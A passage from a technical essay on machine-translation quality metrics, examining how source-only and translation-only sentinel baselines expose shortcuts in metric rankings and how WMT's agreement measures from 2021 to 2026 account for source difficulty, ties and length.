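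GEMBA-MQM's correlation changed little, from 0.449 pooled to 0.434 within sources. It rose in the ranking because the metrics above it fell, XCOMET-Ensemble by 0.23 and MetricX-23 by 0.25. Perrella and colleagues suggest that GPT-4, on which GEMBA-MQM runs, is less likely to exploit such regularities because it wasn't trained specifically on human translation scores. That fits the argument about regression, but training on human scores does not by itself produce a large gap between the two correlations. BLEURT-20 was trained on human scores and its two figures are almost identical (0.378 and 0.371), while COMET, which was too, fell by only 0.03.

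How far GEMBA-MQM rises in rank when translations are grouped by source also depends on the statistic. With Kendall's tau, which uses only the order of the scores, its pooled correlation for Chinese–English is 0.457, already above the source-only metric's 0.397. COMET, at 0.333, still trails the source-only metric. Grouping by source then moves GEMBA-MQM from 3rd to 1st, compared with 7th to 1st under Pearson. Perrella and colleagues say that their findings do not depend on the choice between Pearson and Kendall, which is true of the general pattern but not of the claim that a source-only metric beats GEMBA-MQM.

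Another reason to be cautious about the within-source ranks is that each source had only 12 to 15 translations. Each correlation therefore rests on few scores, and fewer of the differences between metrics are statistically significant. The 35 metrics fall into 24 ranks on the pooled correlation but only 14 on the within-source correlation, so a metric can move up several ranks partly because there are fewer ranks.

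### English–German and Hebrew–English

The appendix to the same paper has results for the two other language pairs, and the effect is weaker in both.

| Metric | English–German: pooled | Within-system | Within-source | Hebrew–English: pooled | Within-system | Within-source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-Ensemble | 0.695 | 0.676 | 0.538 | 0.556 | 0.515 | 0.479 |
| MetricX-23 | 0.585 | 0.547 | 0.507 | 0.548 | 0.509 | 0.441 |
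| **Translation-only** | 0.561 | 0.522 | 0.396 | 0.339 | 0.343 | 0.104 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.502 | 0.446 | 0.482 | 0.401 | 0.354 | 0.431 |
| BLEURT-20 | 0.484 | 0.455 | 0.492 | 0.382 | 0.344 | 0.418 |
| **Source-only** | 0.469 | 0.502 | 0.000 | 0.334 | 0.336 | 0.000 |
| **Reference-only** | 0.464 | 0.492 | 0.000 | 0.301 | 0.299 | 0.000 |
| COMET | 0.432 | 0.363 | 0.508 | 0.401 | 0.367 | 0.421 |
| BLEU | 0.192 | 0.140 | 0.310 | 0.220 | 0.189 | 0.260 |

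For English–German, the source-only metric still beat COMET on the pooled correlation, but by 0.04 instead of 0.14, and it fell behind GEMBA-MQM and BLEURT-20. It beat all three on the within-system correlation. For Hebrew–English, it lost to all three on both measures but stayed ahead of BLEU. GEMBA-MQM's rank also changed less, from 6th on the pooled correlation to 3rd within sources for English–German, and from 5th to 2nd for Hebrew–English.

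The minimum share of variation between sources, calculated as before, is 22% for English–German and 11% for Hebrew–English. These shares could be low because difficulty varies less in those test sets or because the source-only metric was worse at predicting it. The second explanation is plausible for Hebrew, because WMT first released MQM scores for Hebrew–English in 2023 and the second stage of training therefore contained none. The other learned metrics presumably lacked them too, but XCOMET's pooled correlation fell much less from Chinese to Hebrew (0.650 to 0.556) than the source-only metric's did (0.540 to 0.334). Perhaps a network's ability to predict source difficulty transfers to a new language less well than its ability to detect errors. English–German also differs in that its segments are whole paragraphs.

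The evidence that a source-only metric can beat established metrics is strong for one language pair, mixed for the second and absent for the third. In all three pairs, however, a network can predict a real part of the human scores without seeing the translation.

### Judging a translation by itself

The translation-only metric's success is only partly due to a shortcut, because grammar and natural wording are part of translation quality and a reader can judge them without the source. For this reason, Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, trained a fluency metric on the translation alone and modelled its input on sentinel-cand.

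Even so, most of the translation-only metric's pooled correlation for Chinese–English could come from estimating how hard the source is to translate. Its correlation of 0.580 is only 0.04 above the source-only metric's, and the two metrics' scores correlate at 0.78. A translation usually keeps the topic and names of its source and roughly follows its length, so a network can infer a good deal about the source from the translation.

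The within-source correlation removes the benefit of such guesses. By this measure the metric scores 0.201, about the same as BLEU (0.208) and less than half of XCOMET's 0.421. It does better on English–German, where its 0.396 is higher than BLEU (0.310) and chrF (0.336), even though both of those use a reference. For Hebrew–English it scores only 0.104.

Fluency probably does not fully explain these figures. Translations of the same source also differ in relative length, which a translation-only metric can exploit to some extent. Human raters may contribute too, because a metric that ignores the source will agree with raters who pay it too little attention. In *Bias Mitigation in Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, Behnke, Fomicheva and Specia (2022) describe how one of them, a native German speaker, checked 1,000 English–German translations and found 145 that were grammatical but did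 not preserve the meaning of the source. The rating instructions reserved scores above 70 for translations that preserved the meaning, but more than half of the 145 had scored higher.

Fluency is also a poor substitute for overall quality. Shayegh and colleagues divided MQM penalties into those for fluency and those for adequacy, which is how well a translation conveys the source's meaning, and compared every pair of systems in the 2023 data. Ranking by fluency and ranking by adequacy gave different results in 33% of pairs for Chinese–English and 26% for English–German. Ranking by all errors together matched the adequacy ranking in 97% and 98% of pairs, but the fluency ranking in only 70% and 76%.

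### Which cue, and which metrics use it

The source-only metric reads whole texts, so its correlation of 0.540 could come from length, names, rare words, topic, style or some mixture of these, and we can't tell which from the score alone. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of weaknesses in language inference data, notes that the success of any partial-input baseline suggests that cues exist but doesn't identify them. The quotation marks in the IT manuals show how wrong a guess about the cause could be. Training a second metric on source length alone and comparing its correlation with 0.540 would show how much length could account for. A similar test with name counts would need to control for length.

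The experiment also doesn't show how COMET or XCOMET arrives at a score. Hard sources do lead to more errors, so a metric that found every error would also give their translations low scores on average. The strong correlation between XCOMET's scores and those of the source-only metric therefore can't show on its own whether XCOMET is detecting errors or guessing. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which concerns AI judges that look for mistakes in the work of AI agents, also distinguishes between a cue that exists and a cue that a model uses. It moves one cue while leaving the error in place, so any change in the judge's answer must come from the cue.

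In language inference, one well-known study found that a model mostly did not rely on a cue it could have used. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took examples that a simple model could probably solve by shortcut. They kept the hypothesis and rewrote the context (the premise, in ordinary language inference) so that the correct label changed. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would keep giving the old label. Across 600 such examples, a model trained on both parts gave the new label 75% to 90% of the time for seven of the eight kinds of change, and 42% of the time for the change from neutral to implied. The training data did allow shortcuts, since a model with only one part of the input reached 70% accuracy on SNLI, but the full model had still learned to use the rest.

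That study covered one model and two datasets. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the approach to more tasks and found that some models given the full input do rely on such cues, depending on the task and the data. We therefore can't assume that the result for language inference holds for translation metrics without testing it. Sun and colleagues ran this kind of test by shuffling the sources, and their models failed it.

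Behnke and colleagues trained MonoTransQuest, a leading reference-free metric from 2020, on both the source and the translation, and withheld one only at test time. This measures what a trained model depends on, whereas training on one text measures how much information that text contains. They used a newer dataset with more varied topics. Sun and colleagues had created its predecessor partly to prevent such shortcuts. For English–German and English–Chinese, the metric still did well with only the translation. For Romanian–English it needed both texts, probably because that dataset has many fluent translations with the wrong meaning. For Russian–English, where the texts came from Reddit and a collection of quotations, the source alone was a good predictor. A large drop in performance is hard to interpret, because the metric's training data included no inputs with a missing text. A small drop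 is more informative, because the metric evidently did not need the missing text.

A model's failure with partial input doesn't prove that a dataset has no shortcuts. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, put one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis, so that only the two words together revealed the label. A model with both sentences could reach perfect accuracy by reading the code, while a model with only one could do no better than chance. Similarly, a translation metric needs both texts to calculate the ratio of their lengths, so source-only and translation-only metrics can miss a shortcut that COMET could use.

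## How shared-task rankings treated metrics that guess

Between 2021 and 2024, WMT's organisers changed their measures of agreement several times, and each change affected how much a metric could gain by guessing how hard a source is. In 2021 they used a pooled correlation for segments. In 2022 they averaged 201 results across different language pairs, domains and statistics, including pooled, within-system and within-source correlations. In 2023 they cut the list to ten results, including pooled Pearson correlations. In 2024 they dropped Pearson's correlation, and the measures they used in 2024 and 2025 compare a translation only with other translations of the same source.

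This is only a rough natural experiment, because the language pairs, translation systems and competing metrics also changed every year. The sentinel metrics entered the official ranking only in 2024. Their strong 2023 results come from the later analysis by Perrella and colleagues.

The organisers said they made the change because of how people use metrics. According to Freitag and colleagues, most users want to rank translation systems or several translations of one source. The second use is growing, because some systems now generate many candidate translations and use a metric to choose among them. Pearson's correlation also tests whether a metric's scores follow the absolute values of the human scores, which Freitag and colleagues considered a much rarer need. A year later, Lavie and colleagues credited Perrella and colleagues with recommending against comparing translations of different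 sources.

### Soft pairwise accuracy

For whole systems, WMT24 adopted *soft pairwise accuracy*. From 2021 to 2023 the organisers had used ordinary pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that a metric and the human scores put in the same order. That measure counts a near-tie as much as a clear difference, so when people find two systems almost equally good, a metric gains or loses a full point more or less by chance.

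The soft version compares degrees of certainty. For systems A and B, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Average each system's human scores and take the difference.
2. For each source, decide at random whether to swap the two systems' scores, then recompute the difference. Repeat this 1,000 times.
3. Count the share of these shuffles in which A's lead is at least as large as its real lead. This is the p-value. It is near 0 if A is clearly better and near 1 if B is.
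4. Do the same with the metric's scores.
5. Subtract the absolute difference between the two p-values from 1.

The metric's result is its average score over all pairs of systems. Suppose the human p-value for a pair is 0.45 and the metric's is 0.55. Ordinary accuracy gives the metric 0 for this pair, because it ranks the two systems in the opposite order from the human ratings, while the soft version gives it 0.90. If the human p-value is 0.02, strong evidence that A is better, and the metric's is 0.98, equally strong evidence for B, the soft version gives it only 0.04.

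A penalty that depends only on the source has no effect here, as in any comparison of system averages. For a source-only metric, the difference between two systems is zero in every shuffle, so the p-value is the same for every pair. The metric's soft pairwise accuracy then depends on the human p-values and presumably on which system the software lists first, and it should be near 0.5 over many pairs.

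### Pairwise accuracy with tie calibration

For segments, WMT24 kept a measure it had introduced the year before, taken from *Ties Matter*. It looks at every pair of translations of the same source and counts the share on which the metric and the human scores agree:

accuracy = (pairs in the correct order + ties correctly predicted) / all pairs

People often give two translations the same score, but a network that outputs decimals almost never does. *Tie calibration* therefore counts a pair as tied if a metric's scores for the two translations differ by no more than a threshold. For each metric and test set, the organisers choose the threshold that gives that metric its highest accuracy.

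Suppose four translations of a source have human penalties of 0, 0, 0 and 1, and a metric scores them 0.91, 0.90, 0.88 and 0.80, where higher is better. Without a threshold for ties, the metric gets three of the six pairs right, those involving the last translation, and the three human ties wrong, for an accuracy of 50%. With a threshold of 0.05, it gets all six right.

A very large threshold turns every pair into a tie, so the metric's accuracy equals the share of pairs that people scored equally. Any metric can therefore reach at least this accuracy. A source-only metric gets exactly this accuracy because it gives every translation of the same source the same score.

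### WMT24 with the sentinels entered

The overall ranking averaged six results, one for systems and one for segments in each of three language pairs. These are some of the 26 metrics:

| Metric | English–German: systems | Segments | English–Spanish: systems | Segments | Japanese–Chinese: systems | Segments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMetrics-MT | 0.883 | 0.542 | 0.804 | 0.686 | 0.873 | 0.561 | 0.725 |
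| MetricX-24 | 0.874 | 0.532 | 0.799 | 0.685 | 0.897 | 0.539 | 0.721 |
| XCOMET | 0.905 | 0.530 | 0.791 | 0.688 | 0.890 | 0.510 | 0.719 |
| GEMBA-ESA | 0.793 | 0.507 | 0.838 | 0.683 | 0.908 | 0.539 | 0.711 |
| COMET | 0.879 | 0.482 | 0.778 | 0.683 | 0.813 | 0.496 | 0.688 |
| **Translation-only** | 0.822 | 0.517 | 0.785 | 0.683 | 0.610 | 0.481 | 0.650 |
| CometKiwi | 0.732 | 0.467 | 0.693 | 0.684 | 0.776 | 0.490 | 0.640 |
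| BLEU | 0.736 | 0.431 | 0.512 | 0.680 | 0.740 | 0.435 | 0.589 |
| **Source-only** | 0.406 | 0.429 | 0.580 | 0.680 | 0.546 | 0.435 | 0.513 |
| **Reference-only** | 0.405 | 0.429 | 0.581 | 0.680 | 0.545 | 0.435 | 0.513 |

The source-only metric scored 0.513, against the winner's 0.725, and finished in the last group with the reference-only metric and one ordinary entrant, XLsimMQM (0.515). A score of 0.513 is roughly what a metric would get by outputting the same number every time. The source-only metric's three system results average 0.51, as expected, and the reference-only metric's are within 0.001 of them, although the two networks read different texts. On English–Spanish, the source-only metric even beat BLEU at ranking systems. That result is evidence only about BLEU, because the source-only metric had no basis for preferring one system to another.

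On the English–Spanish segments, the source-only metric scored 0.680 and the best metric, bright-qe, scored only 0.689. The scores were this close because the translations were very good. Of the 15 translators in the human evaluation, 14 of them machines, 12 averaged less than one penalty point (a single minor error) per segment. Most translations therefore had no marked errors, and 68% of the pairs were ties. A metric that always predicts a tie is right on all of those. The other 25 metrics could do better only on the remaining 32%, and the best of them gained less than one percentage point overall.

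Freitag and colleagues acknowledge that averaging results with different ranges gives some results more weight than others. The English–Spanish segment results hardly affect the final order because the best and worst metrics differ by only 0.009, compared with 0.113 for English–German segments and 0.126 for Japanese–Chinese segments.

Dropping the pooled correlation changed the top of the ranking less than one might expect. When Perrella and colleagues restricted the 2023 comparison to translations of the same source, the correlations of XCOMET and MetricX fell the most in absolute terms. A year later, newer versions of both still shared first place under measures that gave no credit for merely predicting how difficult a source is. They tied with MetaMetrics-MT, which combines several metrics and relies heavily on the 2023 version of MetricX. Guessing may have inflated the pooled correlations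 of XCOMET and MetricX, but it doesn't explain why they are among the best metrics.

GEMBA-ESA, a successor to GEMBA-MQM that is also not trained on human scores, came just behind the winners. It was strongest on English–Spanish and Japanese–Chinese. Both pairs were new to the task, so the trained metrics had no human scores for them to learn from. Freitag and colleagues suggest this may have put those metrics at a disadvantage.

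The translation-only metric did far better than the source-only one. Its average of 0.650 was slightly higher than CometKiwi's and put it in the same group, although CometKiwi also uses the source. On English–German segments it beat COMET, which uses both the source and a reference. It was much weaker at ranking Japanese–Chinese systems, where it scored 0.13 below BLEU. Comparing translations of the same source removes the direct benefit of predicting which texts are hard, but a metric can still do well by scoring how a translation reads.

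A metric can also gain accuracy by guessing which sources have tied translations. Take an easy source whose three translations are all perfect and a hard one whose three translations have penalties of 0, 5 and 10. Suppose a metric orders translations at random, but spreads its scores widely on hard sources and hardly at all on easy ones. With a suitable threshold for calling a tie, it gets all three pairs right on the easy source and, on average, half of the three pairs on the hard source. Its accuracy is then 75%, against 50% for a constant score, without detecting any errors. Human and network scores can both vary more on long texts, so a metric could use length to predict ties. One could test for this by shuffling a metric's scores among the translations of each source and recalculating its accuracy. Any accuracy above the share of tied pairs would come from predicting where ties occur.

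### Pairwise Difference Pearson

The pairwise accuracy also ignores the size of differences. Confusing a perfect translation with one that has a misplaced comma costs as much as confusing it with one that reverses the meaning. Dilanni and Deutsch designed Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP) to take size into account without comparing translations of different sources. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are a metric's scores for two translations of one source, and *y*₁ and *y*₂ the human scores, then

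PDP = Σ (*x*₁ − *x*₂)(*y*₁ − *y*₂) / √[Σ (*x*₁ − *x*₂)² × Σ (*y*₁ − *y*₂)²]

where each sum runs over all such pairs in the test set. This is an ordinary Pearson correlation between differences. No means appear in it because Dilanni and Deutsch enter each pair in both orders, which makes the average difference zero.

Unlike the within-source correlation, PDP puts the differences from all sources into one calculation. Metric Q, from the invented grid of three systems and three sources, had a perfect within-source correlation. In the PDP formula, its sum of products is 30 and the two sums of squares are 18 and 54, so its PDP is 30 / √972, or 0.96. The PDP is slightly below 1 because Q's scores have the same range for every source, while the human scores range over 2 points for the short source and 4 for the others.

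On the English–German data from WMT24, the choice of measure moves some metrics a long way. Ranks out of 26 are in parentheses.

| Metric | Pooled Pearson | Within-source Pearson | Pairwise accuracy | PDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET | 0.459 (1) | 0.404 (2) | 0.530 (3) | 0.443 (1) |
| MetricX-24 | 0.393 (4) | 0.403 (3) | 0.532 (2) | 0.383 (4) |
| COMET | 0.311 (9) | 0.381 (4) | 0.482 (11) | 0.322 (7) |
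| GEMBA-ESA | 0.282 (12) | 0.361 (7) | 0.507 (7) | 0.319 (9) |
| CometKiwi | 0.229 (16) | 0.244 (17) | 0.467 (12) | 0.288 (11) |
| BLEURT-20 | 0.332 (8) | 0.372 (6) | 0.486 (10) | 0.281 (13) |
| **Translation-only** | 0.306 (10) | 0.298 (11) | 0.517 (6) | 0.223 (16) |
| BLEU | 0.149 (22) | 0.196 (22) | 0.431 (23) | 0.151 (23) |
| **Source-only** | 0.262 (13) | 0.000 (25) | 0.429 (25) | 0.000 (25) |
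| **Reference-only** | 0.246 (15) | 0.000 (25) | 0.429 (25) | 0.000 (25) |

All four columns use the same translations and human scores, so they can be compared much more cleanly than results from different years. The source-only metric would have finished 13th under the pooled correlation, ahead of CometKiwi and BLEU, but it shares last place under each of the other three measures.

However, the pooled advantage was smaller in 2024 than in 2023. On English–German, the source-only metric beat COMET by 0.04 in 2023 but trailed it by 0.05 in 2024. Its 2024 correlation of 0.262 implies that at least 7% of the variation in human scores was between sources, compared with at least 22% in 2023. Either source difficulty varied less in the new test set or the metric was worse at predicting it.

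The translation-only metric falls from 6th under pairwise accuracy to 16th under PDP. To find out why, Dilanni and Deutsch built an artificial metric for each category of MQM error, which counted only the human-marked penalties in that category. PDP tended to rank these metrics higher when the errors in their category were more severe on average (a rank correlation of 0.74, against 0.30 for pairwise accuracy). The number of errors in the category was more closely related to the ranking under pairwise accuracy (0.66, against 0.40 for PDP). The translation-only metric may therefore be good at spotting frequent but minor fluency problems, which are enough to put two similar translations in the right order. Predicting where ties occur might also contribute, since it improves pairwise accuracy but not PDP.

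Dilanni and Deutsch treat the low rank of the translation-only metric as evidence for PDP. This is slightly circular, because they assumed from the start that a good measure should rank the sentinels low. Their test with human annotators is more persuasive. The 2023 data include two further rounds of human annotation, which can be ranked as if they were metrics. On English–German, PDP ranked them 1st and 2nd, while pairwise accuracy ranked them 5th and 8th, behind several automatic metrics. If people are better judges of translation than metrics are, PDP gave the more sensible result.

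They ran four noise tests on perfect scores and recorded how far each measure fell from its perfect result towards that of random guessing. Adding a random amount per source lowered only the pooled correlation. The pooled correlation and PDP fell least when every score received independent noise, and also when one system received a bonus on every source. Both were more sensitive to a single extreme score, a familiar weakness of Pearson's correlation that clipping the scores can reduce.

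Source length can still affect PDP. A source whose score differences are ten times as large, for both the metric and the annotators, contributes a hundred times as much to the sums. With summed MQM penalties, such sources are probably often the long ones. Guessing which sources are long doesn't help a metric that orders translations at random, but a metric that orders them well can raise its PDP by spreading its scores more on long sources. Metric Q could have gone from 0.96 to 1 this way. Strict and lenient annotators cause a similar imbalance, and Dilanni and Deutsch note that PDP assumes raters spread their scores consistently.

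### How many human ratings a metric saves

Comparing score differences also turns out to be the right approach when a metric supplements human evaluation. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, combine a small set of human-rated sources with a much larger set that only a metric has scored. They estimate the difference between two systems as

λ × (metric's average difference on the unrated sources) + average over the rated sources of (human difference − λ × metric's difference)

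The estimate uses the human-rated sources to correct the metric's errors, and λ controls how much weight the metric gets. Suppose that on the rated sources people put system A ahead by 1.0 point and the metric puts it ahead by only 0.6, while on the unrated sources the metric puts A ahead by 0.8. The metric was 0.4 too low on the rated sources, so with λ set to 1, the estimate is 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2. For any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average even if the metric is biased, and a good metric makes it more precise.

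When there are many more unrated than rated sources, the share of human ratings that the metric saves is about *r*², where *r* is the correlation between the human and metric score differences for the two systems. Gao and colleagues average this share over all pairs of systems and call the result the Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio. A ratio of 0.4 means that about 40% fewer rated sources give the same precision. Squaring removes the sign of *r*, so a metric that reliably prefers the worse translation would also save ratings, and the ratio therefore does not measure agreement.

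On six datasets from WMT22 to WMT24, this ratio ranked metrics much as PDP did, but quite differently from measures based on system averages. It also separated metrics better than soft pairwise accuracy did. On Japanese–English, 500 of 595 pairs of metrics differed statistically significantly under the ratio, compared with 338 under soft pairwise accuracy. Gao and colleagues regard soft pairwise accuracy as a heuristic, because a p-value is neither the size of a difference nor a calibrated probability.

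A source-only metric saves no ratings here, because it always gives the two systems the same score. If people rate the two systems on different sources, one must estimate each system's average separately, and the saving depends on the within-system correlation. The source-only metric reached a correlation of 0.561 on Chinese–English in 2023, which would save roughly 0.561², or 31%, of the ratings. Knowing which texts are hard helps to correct for one system having received harder texts.

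Scoring two systems on different sources raises the variance of the comparison, and the size of the increase also shows how strongly human scores depend on the source. Gao and colleagues calculated this increase for comparisons based only on human scores. If both systems' scores vary equally, dividing the fractional increase by one plus that increase gives the correlation between the two systems' human scores on the same sources.

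| Data | Human scores | Rise in variance | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German 2022 | MQM | 128% | 0.56 |
| English–Russian 2022 | MQM | 181% | 0.64 |
| Chinese–English 2022 | MQM | 128% | 0.56 |
| English–Chinese 2023 | direct assessment | 16% | 0.14 |
| Japanese–English 2023 | direct assessment | 18% | 0.15 |
| Czech–Ukrainian 2024 | error span annotation | 56% | 0.36 |

These conversions are rough because the percentages are averages over many pairs of systems, but the gap between MQM and direct assessment is large. This is consistent with MQM adding up penalties, though the language pairs, years and annotators also differ. The annotators could account for much of the gap, because if one strict person marks every translation of a text, all the translations get low scores.

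### WMT25 and WMT26

WMT25 kept both of the previous year's measures and extended them to 16 language pairs. The organisers chose source texts with a network that predicts difficulty from the source alone, a successor to the sentinel trained on WMT data up to 2024, and also entered this network as a baseline. These are averages over the 14 pairs with reference translations:

| Metric | Systems | Segments | Average |
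|---|---|---|---|
| TASER-Ref | 0.846 | 0.549 | 0.698 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.791 | 0.558 | 0.674 |
| GEMBA-v2 | 0.811 | 0.533 | 0.672 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.543 | 0.657 |
| COMET | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.624 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.530 | 0.621 |
| **Translation-only** | 0.572 | 0.494 | 0.533 |
| CometKiwi | 0.526 | 0.484 | 0.505 |
| **Source-only** | 0.509 | 0.193 | 0.351 |

The source-only metric's segment result fell to 0.193 because most of the human scores were now on a 0–100 scale, where exact ties are rarer. Its system result stayed near 0.5.

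Lavie and colleagues write that the sentinels ranked low throughout, as they should. This is fair to the source-only metric but generous to the translation-only metric, which again beat CometKiwi. On the two language pairs without references, English–Italian and English–Maasai, the translation-only metric averaged 0.542, almost level with MetricX-25 at 0.548.

The larger surprise was how well older methods did. YiSi-1, BERTScore and chrF took the top three places at the segment level. The first two compare the meanings of words in the translation and the reference. The leaders at the system level were TASER-Ref, which prompts OpenAI's reasoning model o3, and GPT-4.1. Learned metrics had won at WMT24 under the same measures, so losing the benefit of guessing does not explain their weaker results. Lavie and colleagues point to harder and longer texts, fewer segments and a wider range of languages.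 When they replaced soft pairwise accuracy with ordinary pairwise accuracy, the results barely changed.

Some translation systems had used automatic metrics as training targets, so the organisers repeated the comparison without those systems. COMET's score rose from 0.709 to 0.770. The translation-only metric's score rose the most, from 0.572 to 0.684. This metric shares its encoder and much of its training data with COMET, so systems trained to score well on COMET may have done so partly through features visible in the translation alone.

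Other competitions have followed the same approach. The *Speech Translation Metrics track* at IWSLT, a conference on spoken language translation, uses soft pairwise accuracy at the system level and a within-source version of Kendall's tau at the segment level.

WMT announced that WMT26 would again evaluate score prediction for segments and whole systems. The human scores came from the side-by-side form of error span annotation, and the results appeared at the conference in Budapest in late October. The findings paper, listed in the conference programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page, gives its main result in its subtitle: "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators".

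WMT26 also let entrants who only marked errors compete in score prediction. WMT converted their errors to a score by starting at 100 and subtracting 10 points for each major error and 2.5 for each minor one, with a minimum of 0. Like MQM, this conversion does not divide by length.

### The cost of comparing only within sources

A within-source comparison needs several translations of each source, and they have to differ in quality. WMT can supply translations from about 20 systems, but as those systems improve, more of their translations are equally good. On English–Spanish in 2024, there were almost no differences in quality left to measure. The WMT25 organisers responded by choosing harder texts and by having people rate only the half of the inputs that the systems had translated most differently. Both steps leave more differences to compare, but they make the test set less like everyday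 text.

The measures also don't test whether a metric's scores reflect absolute quality. A metric could rank the translations of each source perfectly and still score a flawless translation of a contract below a poor translation of a greeting. That is a problem for someone who has only one translation of each text and must decide which translations need a human editor.

Lavie and colleagues tested how well each metric could find catastrophic translations, meaning those with a human score below 10 out of 100. They chose the best threshold for each metric and reported F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of catastrophic translations found. On English–Serbian, where some systems wrote in the wrong script, a second human annotator scored 86%, Claude 4 scored 73%, the translation-only metric 32% and the source-only metric 8%. The source-only metric sees only the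 English text, which gives no sign that a system will use the wrong alphabet. On English–Arabic, the source-only metric reached 76%. More than a dozen other metrics got exactly the same score, probably because a metric can reach it by flagging every translation if about 61% of them are catastrophic.

WMT26 added an official test of absolute quality, in which participants label each translation as error-free or not. WMT (2026) describes the task as finding segments that can be published without further human work. For their entry, described in *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) used a similar definition during development, requiring a human score of at least 85 and no marked error. Because the new annotation method might shift that threshold, they looked for a prompt whose results changed little when the threshold moved, rather than simply picking the one with the best result on older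 data.

The task's measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is Pearson's correlation applied to yes-or-no labels. It pools all sources, so guessing can help again. Take the earlier example in which systems mistranslate 20% of short sources and 60% of long ones, and suppose there are 100 translations of each kind. A program that calls every short translation error-free and every long one faulty is right about 80 of the short and 60 of the long ones. Its coefficient is

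(80 × 60 − 20 × 40) / √(100 × 120 × 80 × 100) = 0.41

A metric that scores translations by source length alone can earn credit in a ranking without using the translations at all. That credit is partly deserved, because a warning that long texts often contain errors has some value to an agency deciding where to send its editors. But the same metric would pass every faulty short translation and hold back every good long one. Entering a source-only metric as a baseline would show how much of a competitor's result such guessing could explain. WMT's planned baselines for score prediction in 2026 did not include one.

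## Correlations between metric scores and length in real data

Perrella and colleagues plotted the scores of XCOMET-Ensemble, the top metric of 2023, against translation length in the Chinese–English test set. The scores fall as translations get longer. Above 400 characters, or roughly 70 words, XCOMET-Ensemble almost never gives more than 0.9 out of 1.

Human scores for the same translations also fall with length on average, so a good metric's scores should fall somewhat too. But the annotators rated many of the translations over 400 characters as perfect or nearly perfect. Perrella and colleagues therefore suspect that XCOMET-Ensemble gives long translations lower scores regardless of their quality.

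Even the best possible predictor would have a ceiling like this if it were trained by regression on human scores. In the earlier invented example with an imperfect error signal, no long translation can score above −1.36, although 40% of them should score 0. The plot shows that XCOMET-Ensemble fails to recognise flawless long translations, but it doesn't show why. A metric that ignored length but wrongly flagged an error in one sentence out of ten would rate 90% of flawless one-sentence translations as error-free, but only 35% of flawless ten-sentence ones.

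Most of the other regression-based metrics, including the sentinels, also almost never give very high scores to long translations. In contrast, GEMBA-MQM and MaTESe, which produce MQM-style scores from the errors they mark, both gave their top score to several translations of more than 1,200 characters. Metrics of this kind give a perfect score whenever they find no errors, regardless of the translation's length.

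By contrast, BLEURT-20's scores for translations over 1,000 characters lie between about 0.4 and 0.8, and COMET's scores follow a similar pattern. Both very high and very low scores disappear at this length, whereas a simple length penalty would lower all the scores. This may be partly because long passages mix good and bad sentences, and partly because the test sets contain few passages this long, so extreme scores are less likely to appear.

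### Agreement with the source-only metric

Perrella and colleagues also compared the metrics' scores with those of the source-only metric. On Chinese–English, the four leading metrics had pooled correlations of 0.690 to 0.750 with that metric. Their correlations with human scores were lower, from 0.625 to 0.650. CometKiwi, COMET and BLEURT-20 correlated moderately with the sentinel metrics. GEMBA-MQM correlated with them less than the other leading metrics did, and BLEU and chrF hardly correlated with them at all.

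Perrella and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt the leading metrics, but they note that the metrics and the sentinels are all transformer networks trained by regression on largely the same data, which probably explains some of the agreement.

Later data support the caveat. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) reports correlations between metrics over about 14,000 scores per language pair. For Czech–German, XCOMET correlated at 0.709 with CometKiwi, a related regression metric, but at only 0.403 and 0.436 with two versions of the LLM judge GEMBA-ESA. Those two versions correlated with each other at 0.732, although they run on different language models. For English–Arabic, however, XCOMET correlated more strongly with MetricX (0.565) than with the related CometKiwi (0.494).

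### How much agreement to expect

We need a standard of comparison to tell whether a correlation of 0.750 with a metric that never reads the translation is as bad as it sounds. Perrella and colleagues don't calculate one, but we can do so from their figures. Let *H* be the human score, *M* the metric's score and *S* the source-only metric's score, and let *r* be the pooled correlation between two of them.

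A metric that reproduced the human scores perfectly (*M* = *H*) would correlate with the source-only metric at 0.540, as the human scores do.

Now suppose that the metric makes random mistakes that have nothing to do with the source, so that *M* is *H* plus noise. The noise makes *M* more variable without changing its covariance with *S*, and the correlation falls to

*r*(*M*, *S*) = *r*(*H*, *S*) × *r*(*H*, *M*) = 0.540 × 0.650 = 0.35

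A *calibrated* predictor behaves differently. Its score is the expected human score given everything it has extracted from its input, including whatever the source-only metric knows. What remains, *H* − *M*, can't correlate with *M* or with *S*, because the predictor could then have used that correlation to lower its squared error. The covariance of *H* with *S* therefore equals that of *M* with *S*, and the covariance of *H* with *M* equals the variance of *M*. Dividing by the standard deviations (sd) gives

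*r*(*H*, *M*) = sd(*M*) / sd(*H*)

*r*(*H*, *S*) = *r*(*M*, *S*) × sd(*M*) / sd(*H*) = *r*(*M*, *S*) × *r*(*H*, *M*)

and so

*r*(*M*, *S*) = *r*(*H*, *S*) / *r*(*H*, *M*) = 0.540 / 0.650 = 0.83

The less certain the predictor is about errors, the lower its correlation with people and the higher its correlation with the source-only metric. These are the results for all four metrics ("QE" marks the reference-free versions):

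| Metric | With people | With the source-only metric | Expected if mistakes are random | Expected if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-Ensemble | 0.650 | 0.750 | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| XCOMET-QE-Ensemble | 0.647 | 0.736 | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| MetricX-23 | 0.625 | 0.690 | 0.34 | 0.86 |
| MetricX-23-QE | 0.647 | 0.712 | 0.35 | 0.83 |

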